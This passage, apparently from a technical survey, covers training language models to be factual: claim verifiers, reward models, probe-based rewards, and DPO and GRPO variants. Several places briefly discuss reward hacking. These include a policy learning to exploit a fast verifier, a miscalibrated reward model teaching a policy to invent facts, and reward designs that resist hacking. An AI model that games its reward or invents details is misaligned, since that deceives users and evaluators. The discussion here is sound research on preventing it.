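The verifier then makes each claim self-contained. "He did so at Windsor Castle" is useless as a search query, so it becomes "King John granted Magna Carta at Windsor Castle." Next, the verifier searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, and a language model judges the claim against that evidence. In this example, the evidence supports the date, contradicts the location because King John granted the charter in a meadow at Runnymede, and probably doesn't mention the weather. If the verifier counts the weather claim as unsupported, the answer's factual precision is 1/3.

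### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ

Three versions of this procedure recur in the literature. The first, FActScore, evaluated biographies, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore adapted it to other subjects.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Every statement | Every statement, minus those that a later check finds irrelevant | Only verifiable events and states |
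| Making claims self-contained | No separate step | A rewriting step after extraction | The extractor sees the neighboring sentences |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google, five queries per claim | Google, one query per claim, up to 10 results |

FActScore is the average factual precision of a model's answers, excluding those in which the model abstains. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions.

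They also found that a verifier needs evidence to judge claims accurately. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it estimated InstructGPT's factual precision at 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. With retrieved passages, the best automatic method for each model came within 2 percentage points of the human score.

That result is less reassuring for training because it compares averages over many biographies, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Random verdicts would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points, while a LLaMA-based verifier using retrieved passages missed it by 14.1. Training needs a separate reward for each answer, and an answer contains only a few dozen claims, so errors cancel much less reliably.

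SAFE uses a search engine instead of Wikipedia, which keeps the evidence current, as *HalluLens* (2025) notes. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracts opinions and personal experiences, and that its relevance check discards some claims worth verifying. *VERISCORE* defines a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Its extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after as context so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims.

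Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, Song and colleagues asked the raters to favor the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce. They also ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. The comparison therefore shows that VeriScore's extractor reduces unverifiable content as intended, but overstates its advantage over the full SAFE procedure.

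VeriScore's claims can also be larger. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, which counts as supported only if every part is supported. If the model had named the wrong state, VeriScore would count one unsupported claim, whereas a finer split could give two supported claims and one unsupported. Precision scores from different extractors are therefore not directly comparable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the steps.

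### How each step fails

Some extracted claims are too vague to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a journal published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, without identifying the review. Others are trivial or repetitive. From one text, SAFE extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Such repetition means the score counts one statement several times. Some statements are also hard to split into separate claims. If a model writes that a championship win solidified Chuck Norris's reputation, a verifier can confirm both the win and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

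Retrieval can miss evidence for a true claim. In the FActScore study, one biography stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This fact is on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper but not on his own page, and the annotators marked the claim as unsupported. Search engines can also miss evidence because they return short snippets. Even after an extensive search, Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era.

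More searching does not always help. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested a verifier that makes one query per claim and tries Wikipedia before Google. It agreed with human annotators 89.31% of the time, more often than SAFE did with five queries. SAFE's extra queries often returned duplicates, and irrelevant results may have distracted the model judging the claim.

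Sources can also be wrong. Wikipedia's article on one film producer listed a single award for his film *Kick* in a table, but a sentence in the same article credited the film with several. An answer that repeated the sentence was false, although part of the page supported it. Niwa and colleagues try to avoid bad sources by accepting evidence from only 1,397 web domains, mostly of public bodies, news organizations and companies. They exclude blogs and two fact-checking sites that might give away the verdict. Their annotators could not settle 29.2% of claims, despite having about nine candidate pages for each. Because facts can change, every verdict in their dataset applies to a stated date.

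Even with suitable evidence, the language model can misjudge a claim. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so an average over all claims hides much of this weakness. Similarly, a reward that counts claims equally penalizes a mistake about the main point no more than a mistake about an aside.

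### Demanding support or looking for contradictions

A verifier also needs a rule for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, such as the one about the rainy morning. VeriScore rejects these claims. The verifier that Chen, Asai and colleagues use accepts them because it checks only for contradictions.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verifier that demands support | Verifier that looks for contradictions |
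|---|---|---|---|
| True and well documented | Confirms it | Accepts | Accepts |
| True but obscure | Nothing relevant | Rejects | Accepts |
| False, with the correct fact on record | Conflicts with it | Rejects | Rejects |
| Invented detail | Nothing relevant | Rejects | Accepts |
| Popular myth | An unreliable page repeats it | Accepts | Accepts |

The number of claims a verifier rejects depends heavily on how it treats inconclusive evidence. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results, which supported 176, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. A verifier that rejects every unsupported claim would reject 45% of them, while one that rejects only contradicted claims would reject about 3%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which of the unsupported claims are hallucinations, so neither percentage is an estimate of the true error rate.

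Better evidence may narrow the gap between refuted and undecided claims. Niwa and colleagues' annotators, who could consult whole web pages, refuted 250 claims and left 559 undecided. That is about one refuted claim for every two undecided, compared with one for every fifteen in the VeriScore study. But Niwa and colleagues drew their questions from misleading information on Japanese social media, which may have produced more statements that a source explicitly contradicts.

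Chen, Asai and colleagues define a correct answer as one in which the evidence supports everything, so their contradiction check is looser than their own standard. However, failed retrieval does less damage with this check. If all the documents for a prompt are irrelevant, every answer passes and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If retrieval finds only some of the relevant evidence, a verifier that requires support favors answers that happen to match the retrieved documents.

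The two rules also encourage different behavior in the policy. Requiring support for each claim favors safe, encyclopedic statements. A rule that only checks for contradictions doesn't penalize invented details that nobody has written about, and "I don't know" passes automatically. In one experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led the model toward true but less relevant statements.

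### Making verification fast enough for training

The original VeriScore makes most of its calls one after another. According to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims requires 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them, which together take about 100 seconds. At that speed, if a training step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, checking the 256 answers in turn would take about seven hours.

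Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept the same procedure but ran the calls in parallel. Their system sends all the sentences to the extractor in one batch and all the claims to the verifier in another, runs searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and spreads the work across several copies of Llama 3.3 70B. This cut the average time per answer from 2 minutes to less than 5 seconds. It reduced waiting more than computation, so the system still needs enough hardware to run a large model many times. The researchers used the original VeriScore for their final evaluation, partly to check that the policy had not merely learned to exploit the fast version. However, both versions use the same basic method, so they may make the same mistakes.

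Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the amount of work needed to check each answer. Before training, they searched the web using a reference answer to each prompt, stored up to 10 pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a simple keyword-based retriever selected the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, read the whole answer and the passages in a single pass, without extracting claims. Depending on answer length, this method handled two to four times as many answers in a given time as a reward based on VeriScore.

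These savings have two drawbacks. If the policy makes a claim about something the reference answer did not cover, the stored pages may contain nothing about it, and a contradiction check will accept the claim even if it is false. Judging the answer as a whole also gives no verdicts on individual claims, which fine-grained credit assignment would need.

VeriFastScore keeps those verdicts while still using a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on VeriScore's outputs to list the claims in an answer and label each one. It searches for evidence for each sentence instead of each claim, and is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 when averaged for each model, but at 0.80 for individual answers, which training uses. It gave the same label as VeriScore to 66% of the claims that VeriScore extracted, gave a different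 label to 17.6%, and missed 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, so they do not count mistakes that both verifiers make.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar facts

Another way to save time is to train a reward model to predict the verdicts. Such a model needs no search during training, but it can use only the facts it has already learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what happens when those facts don't include the answer.

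They hypothesize that a fine-tuned model falls back on the blind guess that would have worked best, on average, for the unfamiliar examples in its training data. They tested this with reward models that judged answers to short questions. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model predicted "correct" more often as test questions became less familiar. When they were all incorrect answers, it predicted "incorrect" more often.

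This creates a problem when the training answers come from a model that has more knowledge than the reward model. Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, on answers by GPT-3.5. They used FActScore to label the answers, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. If GPT-3.5's answers contain many true facts outside Llama 2's knowledge, the reward model can learn to give unfamiliar facts high scores. In tests, it greatly overestimated the rewards for answers on unfamiliar subjects.

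The size of the rewards shows why this matters. If a fact has probability $p$ of being true, stating it has a positive expected reward only when

$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or } p > 0.6.$$

If the labels are accurate, a policy that gains 2 points for each true claim and loses 3 for each false one should leave out claims it estimates are less than 60% likely to be true. But if the reward model labels an invented claim as true, the policy gains 2 points instead of losing 3, and learns to invent more.

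To fix this, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on answers from Llama 2 7B itself. Most of what Llama 2 7B writes about unfamiliar topics is false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar facts low scores. It may reject some true ones, but they argue that underestimating rewards does less harm than overestimating them. They used PPO to train policies with both reward models and measured the share of facts that were true.

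| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two PPO policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from stating fewer false ones. The answers also became less specific on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog and his owner, while the policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

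The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out another. The conservative reward model learned from text much closer to what the policy writes, which could make its scores more accurate even for familiar facts. Training both reward models on Llama's answers and changing only the labels on unfamiliar facts would separate the two effects.

### Reading rewards from a model's activations

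*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) takes the reward from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that learn to make predictions from these activations. The idea is that the activations may encode uncertainty about a statement even when the model's wording is confident.

Gemma 3 12B answered questions that call for long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labeled the claims. One probe learned to find claims and another to predict which were hallucinations. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the policy, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is the relevant score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.

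The reward probes use activations from a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the policy's text, so the policy cannot increase its reward by altering its own activations without improving what it writes. The probes also learned from Gemma's own answers, much as the conservative reward model learned from Llama's.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that reduction required continuing to run the probes after training. Inserting retractions and corrections into an answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points. Resolving the flagged claims themselves accounted for another 13. These figures also depend on generating 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them.

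Only 10 points of the improvement came from changes in the policy's ordinary answers. Training rewarded the policy for dealing with flagged claims rather than for avoiding them, so this gain is a side effect. The trained policy averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original model 63.6, so the gain did not come from making fewer claims. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both.

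Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe-based rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The probes are less thorough, though. In the final tests, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, but they caught only 56% to 61% of all hallucinations.

### Does marking errors make a better reward model?

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared coarse and fine-grained labels for training a reward model. The model judges whether an answer is faithful to a source document it is given, so it does not need to have learned the facts. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to classify whether an answer contained a hallucination and to mark the words at fault. The model received 1 point for a correctly formatted response. If it also judged the whole answer correctly, it received a bonus equal to its span F1, which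 measures how closely the marked words match those marked by people. A second version learned only from whether its judgement of the whole answer was correct.

| Reward model | F1 for judging whole answers | F1 for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 74.58 | 37.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.37 | 44.58 |
| GRPO, whole-answer labels only | 77.40 | 44.43 |
| GRPO, whole-answer labels and marked errors | 78.08 | 50.38 |

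With marked errors, the reward model was 6 points better at locating hallucinations but only 0.7 points better at detecting whether an answer contained one. If a training method uses only a judgment of the whole answer, that small gain may not justify the extra work of marking errors. Marking them is easier to justify when their location affects the reward. In HARPO, an answer with no detected hallucination gets a reward of 1, while any other answer gets a penalty equal to the share of its text that the reward model marks as hallucinated. Even then, GRPO applies the resulting reward to the whole answer.

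The ablation compares reward models, not policies trained with them, so a reward model that locates errors better may not produce a more faithful policy. Yu and colleagues did train policies with the full version, and Qwen3-4B's rate of hallucinated answers on one question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%. But the same reward model judged those answers, so the improvement may be overstated.

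## Training on pairs of more and less factual answers

The simplest way to train on a verifier's scores is to finish all the scoring before training starts. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them, pair a more factual answer with a less factual one, and train on the pairs with DPO. The verifier can be slow because it doesn't run during training. Most early factuality training used this offline method. Its two weaknesses are that a single preference label covers many sentences and that the two answers in a pair usually differ in more than their accuracy.

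### The offline recipe

In 2023, Tian and colleagues had Llama-1 7B write 10 short biographies of each of 296 people, which gave 45 possible pairs per person and 13,320 in total. They dropped pairs with equal factuality scores. They fine-tuned the model on all the sampled biographies before applying DPO to the remaining pairs.

Other groups keep only one pair per prompt. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 answers to each question and paired the best with the worst. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared keeping one pair per prompt with keeping every pair whose scores differed enough. The second method produced 5,126 pairs instead of 3,315, but the trained model's biographies were no more accurate.

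Covering more topics seems to help more than asking more questions about each one. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on about 2,700 questions, 69.0% of its sentences were free of hallucinations if every question was about a different topic, compared with 65.0% if there were three questions per topic.

This method depends on choosing the pairs for their factuality. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that standard DPO, which ignores factuality, often made models worse, for example raising Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 0.182 to 0.238. A version of DPO with a factuality-aware margin lowered the rate in all seven models tested.

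### What a pair does to each sentence

Suppose the prompt asks who Marie Curie was, and the verifier compares two answers of three sentences each.

| Answer | Sentence | True? | Direction of DPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (2/3 true) | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Yes | Up |
| | She won two Nobel Prizes. | Yes | Up |
| | She discovered uranium. | No | Up |
| Rejected (1/3 true) | Marie Curie was born in Kraków. | No | Down |
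| | She discovered polonium with her husband. | Yes | Down |
| | She won three Nobel Prizes. | No | Down |

The pair is correctly labeled, but it pushes the model toward the false statement about Curie's discoveries and away from the true one.

The mathematics shows why DPO cannot avoid this. Let $d_i$ be the change in the log-probability of sentence $s_i$ since the start of training, given the prompt and the sentences before it:

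$$d_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}.$$

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of these terms, so the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\in y_c} d_i \;-\; \beta\sum_{j\in y_r} d_j\Big).$$

At the start of training, every $d_i$ is zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to $d_i$ is $-\beta/2$ for each sentence of the chosen answer and $+\beta/2$ for each sentence of the rejected one, whether or not the sentence is true. The loss therefore pushes the model toward any false sentences in the chosen answer and away from any true ones in the rejected answer. Some of these errors cancel over many pairs, but each prompt has only a few answers, and many false claims appear in just one of them.

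### Scoring by references or by consistency

Tian and colleagues tested two ways to score the answers. The first used FActScore to check claims against Wikipedia. The second used no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that fell in the largest group of matching answers.

The wording of the questions affects this score. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would look like uncertainty about his instrument. A more serious problem is that the score is the size of the largest group of answers, whether or not the original claim belongs to it. If the model nearly always names the same birthplace, a biography that names a different one still gets a high score for that claim. The method therefore favors subjects on which the model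 answers consistently, even when those answers are wrong.

The results for Llama-2 7B below are average numbers of claims per answer, as counted by FActScore.

| Training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medical answers: true | Medical answers: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat (general RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
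| DPO, scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on pairs chosen by checking answers against Wikipedia reduced the share of false claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with Llama-2-Chat. It also produced more true claims than the fine-tuned model. Training on pairs chosen by consistency scores removed almost as many errors from the biographies but lost some correct information. With Llama-1, it reduced the number of true claims per biography by 23%.

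The researchers used FActScore both to select the pairs and to measure the result, so they also hired people to check answers from Llama-1. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers. The improvement was therefore not just an artifact of FActScore. The trained models also wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. The experiments used small models from 2023 and tested them on people and diseases that have Wikipedia pages.

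### Why the answers should come from the model itself

Using the most accurate text available as the chosen answer seems natural. Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama-2 7B, using biographies that the same model had generated with access to retrieved documents. Those biographies had a FActScore of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for biographies generated without retrieval.

| Training | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
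|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on answers from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with retrieval answers chosen and memory answers rejected | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on more accurate text made the model less accurate, and the effect was far larger with DPO. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieved documents that the model had not learned. In their account, training on these facts rewards the model for stating specifics it cannot recall, so it also states specifics about new subjects when it lacks the facts. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar training examples shape how a model responds when it hasn't learned the answer.

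Human-written answers carry the same risk, since the people who write them know things the model does not. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, its FActScore on biographies was 44.7, compared with 53.1 for the pretrained model prompted with examples. False claims nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8 per biography, while true ones rose from 15.3 to 21.1. Longer answers may explain some of the drop in score, because a model that writes more has to include more of what it knows poorly.

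Gu and colleagues saw a similar failure in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they showed the model a reference document while it wrote the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, training lowered its score from 49.2% to 39.4%. Training on the model's ordinary samples raised the score to 77.5%, while training on samples from a different model raised it to only 59.4%. They suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. Answers written from a document probably differ in style from answers written from memory, and DPO can learn that difference instead of accuracy. Neither study shows whether the cause is this difference or unfamiliar facts, but both give evidence against building pairs from text the model did not write from memory.

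### Treating fact-seeking prompts separately

Lin and colleagues had the model separate prompts that call for factual accuracy, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For fine-tuning, they used the pretrained model's own answers to the fact-seeking prompts and human-written answers to the rest. For DPO, they made helpfulness pairs from all prompts and added factuality pairs for the fact-seeking ones. They discarded factuality pairs whose answers differed by more than 0.5 on a five-point helpfulness scale.

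| Training of Llama-2 70B | Biography FActScore | True claims | False claims | Win rate against standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning, DPO on factuality pairs only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on factuality pairs alone removed many errors, but a GPT-4 judge rated the model less helpful. The combination kept the detail and the win rate. Amatya and colleagues later reproduced the gain in factuality but did not confirm the claim that it comes without reducing helpfulness.

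The sorting step mainly protects helpfulness. In a version that started from standard fine-tuning, making factuality pairs from every prompt instead of only fact-seeking ones raised the FActScore slightly, from 45.0 to 46.8, but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Lin and colleagues also tried skipping sentences such as "Of course" when scoring an answer. This reduced the FActScore to 42.9, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences needed checking.

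### FactAlign adds a loss for each sentence

DPO is awkward to apply to single sentences because it needs pairs, and a sentence in one answer often has no counterpart in another. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the starting model. If $d(y)$ is an answer's total log-ratio, its value is

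$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_c\,\sigma\big(\beta(d(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_r\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-d(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_c$ or $\lambda_r$ as appropriate. Training raises desirable answers above the reference point and pushes undesirable ones below it. The function $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so an answer already far on the correct side has little further effect. KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs in its original experiments, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to improve factuality in reasoning models.

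Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, applied KTO to whole answers and to sentences at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lambda_f - v\big((x,s_{<i}),\,s_i\big)\Big).$$

Here $B$ is the batch, $n$ is the number of sentences in the answer, and $\lambda_f$ is the sentence-level counterpart of $\lambda_y$. Each sentence counts as a reply to the prompt plus the sentences before it. A sentence is desirable only if the evidence supports all its claims. A whole answer is desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. The weight $w$ is 2, and $\beta$ is 0.1 for answers and 0.5 for sentences, whose log-ratios are smaller.

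When a desirable answer contains a false sentence, the sentence-level loss weakens the upward push on that sentence but doesn't necessarily reverse it. At the start of training, if all the $\lambda$ weights are 1, the answer-level term pushes every sentence up with a strength of $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. The sentence-level term pushes the false one down with a strength of $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 / n = 0.25/n$, where $n$ is the number of sentences in the answer. The two cancel when the answer has ten sentences. In an answer of 20 sentences, the false sentence still gets a net upward push of 0.0125, compared with 0.0375 for a true one. Longer answers are likely here, because an F1@100 above 0.75 requires more than 60 claims.

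Huang and Chen retrained Gemma 2B without this sentence-level loss to measure its contribution. After one round of training, F1@100 was 73.1 instead of 77.1, and precision was 73.3% instead of 78.4%. The loss plausibly helped, but the evidence is not conclusive, because raising the threshold for a desirable answer from 0.75 to 0.85 lowered F1@100 by almost as much, and the loss sometimes made training unstable. Sampling and checking new answers for three rounds improved F1@100 more than the loss had, bringing it to 86.5.

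Much of FactAlign's overall gain with Gemma came from longer answers. Claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Llama 3 8B already wrote long answers, and its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%. Amatya and colleagues confirmed a gain for the released model but not for one they retrained without FactAlign's general preference data.

### Mask-DPO leaves the wrong sentences out

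Gu and colleagues kept the pairs and changed which sentences count. A verifier called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence, and the loss includes only true sentences from the chosen answer and false ones from the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\!\!\sum_{i\in y_c,\ \text{true}}\!\! d_i \;-\; \beta\!\!\sum_{j\in y_r,\ \text{false}}\!\! d_j\Big).$$

In the Marie Curie example, the mask removes the sentences about uranium and polonium and keeps the other four. The mask stops the uranium claim from being rewarded but does not penalize it, so the model learns to avoid the claim only if it appears in the rejected answer of another pair.

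Sentences with no factual content count as true, and sentences that the verifier cannot confirm count as false. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the mask to isolate its effect, then tested both versions on 177 questions about new topics.

| Training | Sentences without hallucination (ANAH-v2) | Supported claims (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
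| DPO with the mask | 77.5% | 25.6% |

This comes close to the test that Wu and colleagues' experiments lacked, because it changes only which sentences receive credit and keeps the same source of factual judgements. Masking accounts for about a third of the total gain by either measure. The size of the gain is less certain, since it is 9 points when measured with the verifier that selected the pairs but 2 points when measured with FActScore.

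The choice of verifier may matter as much as the mask. Gu and colleagues also trained the same model with Tian and colleagues' method, which used FActScore to choose the pairs. The resulting model scored 56.8% on the ANAH-v2 measure, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's verdicts. The two models' FActScores were much closer, at 22.7% and 23.4%, so some of the difference on ANAH-v2 is probably because a verifier gives higher scores to models trained on its own judgements.

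On biographies, a task outside the training data, Mask-DPO made answers more precise but less informative. It raised precision from 30.3% to 39.4% by cutting false claims from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' coarser method reached 38.0% precision and kept 15.9 true claims, so a reader who wants a full biography might prefer it. Gu and colleagues did not report how DPO without the mask performed on biographies, so the loss of detail may not be due to the mask.

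Masked sentences still influence training as context for the sentences after them. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, criticizes Mask-DPO on this point. In its own experiments, the choice of text left out of the loss but kept as context strongly affected the result. For example, if a true sentence follows a masked error, training makes that sentence more likely after the error, although developers would rather the model not make the error at all. Sentences are also fairly large units, so one wrong date in a rejected answer can lead training to lower the probability of every word in its sentence.

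### When the answers differ in style

Masking removes sentences with the wrong label, but DPO still learns any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected text. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on documents containing new facts, then built preference pairs with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the references only in style. Standard DPO still made these answers less likely, and it did not improve accuracy.

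Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the style-only pairs, treating the model's correct answer as the chosen one. Dropping these pairs would not be enough, because the remaining pairs also differ in style. If a share $p$ of the pairs contains a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3, so the net push toward the reference style is $2 - 3\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0$, while the push toward correct facts remains.

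With this change, the same reference answers did improve accuracy. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The method also lowers the probability of correct reference answers in the reversed pairs. The researchers had to exclude the token that ends an answer from the loss, because otherwise the model repeated itself endlessly. Pairs sampled entirely from one model avoid most of the style difference, but the answers can still differ in length.

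### Matching the lengths of the answers

The more factual answer in a pair is often the shorter one. Suppose two answers contain the same seven true claims, but one adds one false claim and the other adds three. Their precision is 0.88 and 0.70, so the shorter answer is preferred. If most pairs are like this, the policy can lower the loss by writing less, without getting better at telling true statements from false ones.

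DPO also tends to exaggerate such patterns. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained on ordinary preference data wrote answers that were on average much longer than either the chosen or the rejected ones, especially with a small $\beta$. Adding a length term to the loss kept answers close to their original length. Factuality pairs can instead make answers shorter. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training on helpfulness pairs made biographies 22% longer, while training on factuality pairs alone made them 5% shorter.

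Chen, Kulikov and colleagues control length when they select the pairs. From 10 answers to each prompt, they take the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeds 0.1 and

$$\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1,$$

where $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If the rejected answer has 300 words, the chosen one must have between 270 and 330. Prompts with no suitable pair drop out, which left about 3,700 pairs from 4,000 prompts.

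Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the most precise of 10 answers to each prompt, with no limit on length. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO on length-matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims per answer to 25.7. The difference suggests that length matching preserves detail, but the two stages also used different algorithms, and the researchers did not report results for DPO without length matching.

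The DPO model's answers were as long as the original model's, but a GPT-4o judge found them less useful, preferring them in only 37.8% of comparisons. With online training that included a reward for relevance, the figure was 54.4%.

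## One reward for the whole answer

GRPO needs a single number for each answer the policy writes. If a verifier checks thirty claims in a biography, developers have to decide how to combine the verdicts into one reward. A graded reward rises with the share of claims that the evidence supports. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the verifier finds no errors and 0 if it finds any. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model with a graded reward, and Chen, Asai and colleagues trained theirs with an all-or-nothing one, which they argue is harder to hack.

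### Scoring the four answers

The four replies to "Who is Leon Wildes?" show what each reward encourages. Answer A contains eight true claims and two errors, B contains three true claims, C is "I don't know", and D contains twelve true claims, nearly all about immigration law. As before, $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total. The graded reward divides by $T+1$ so that it is defined when an answer makes no claims. The figures in brackets are the GRPO advantages if the four answers form one group.

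| Answer | $S/(T+1)$ | $S/(T+1) + 0.1\log(1+S)$ | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.73 (+0.36) | 0.95 (+0.43) | 0 (−1.73) |
| B: 3 of 3 | 0.75 (+0.42) | 0.89 (+0.30) | 1 (+0.58) |
| C: "I don't know" | 0 (−1.69) | 0 (−1.68) | 1 (+0.58) |
| D: 12 of 12, mostly off the subject | 0.92 (+0.91) | 1.18 (+0.95) | 1 (+0.58) |

Under the first graded reward, A and B get almost the same push. The strongest push is away from "I don't know", which scores 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. D beats B even though both have perfect precision, because the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score of a short answer more than that of a long one. This effect almost disappears for answers with dozens of claims.

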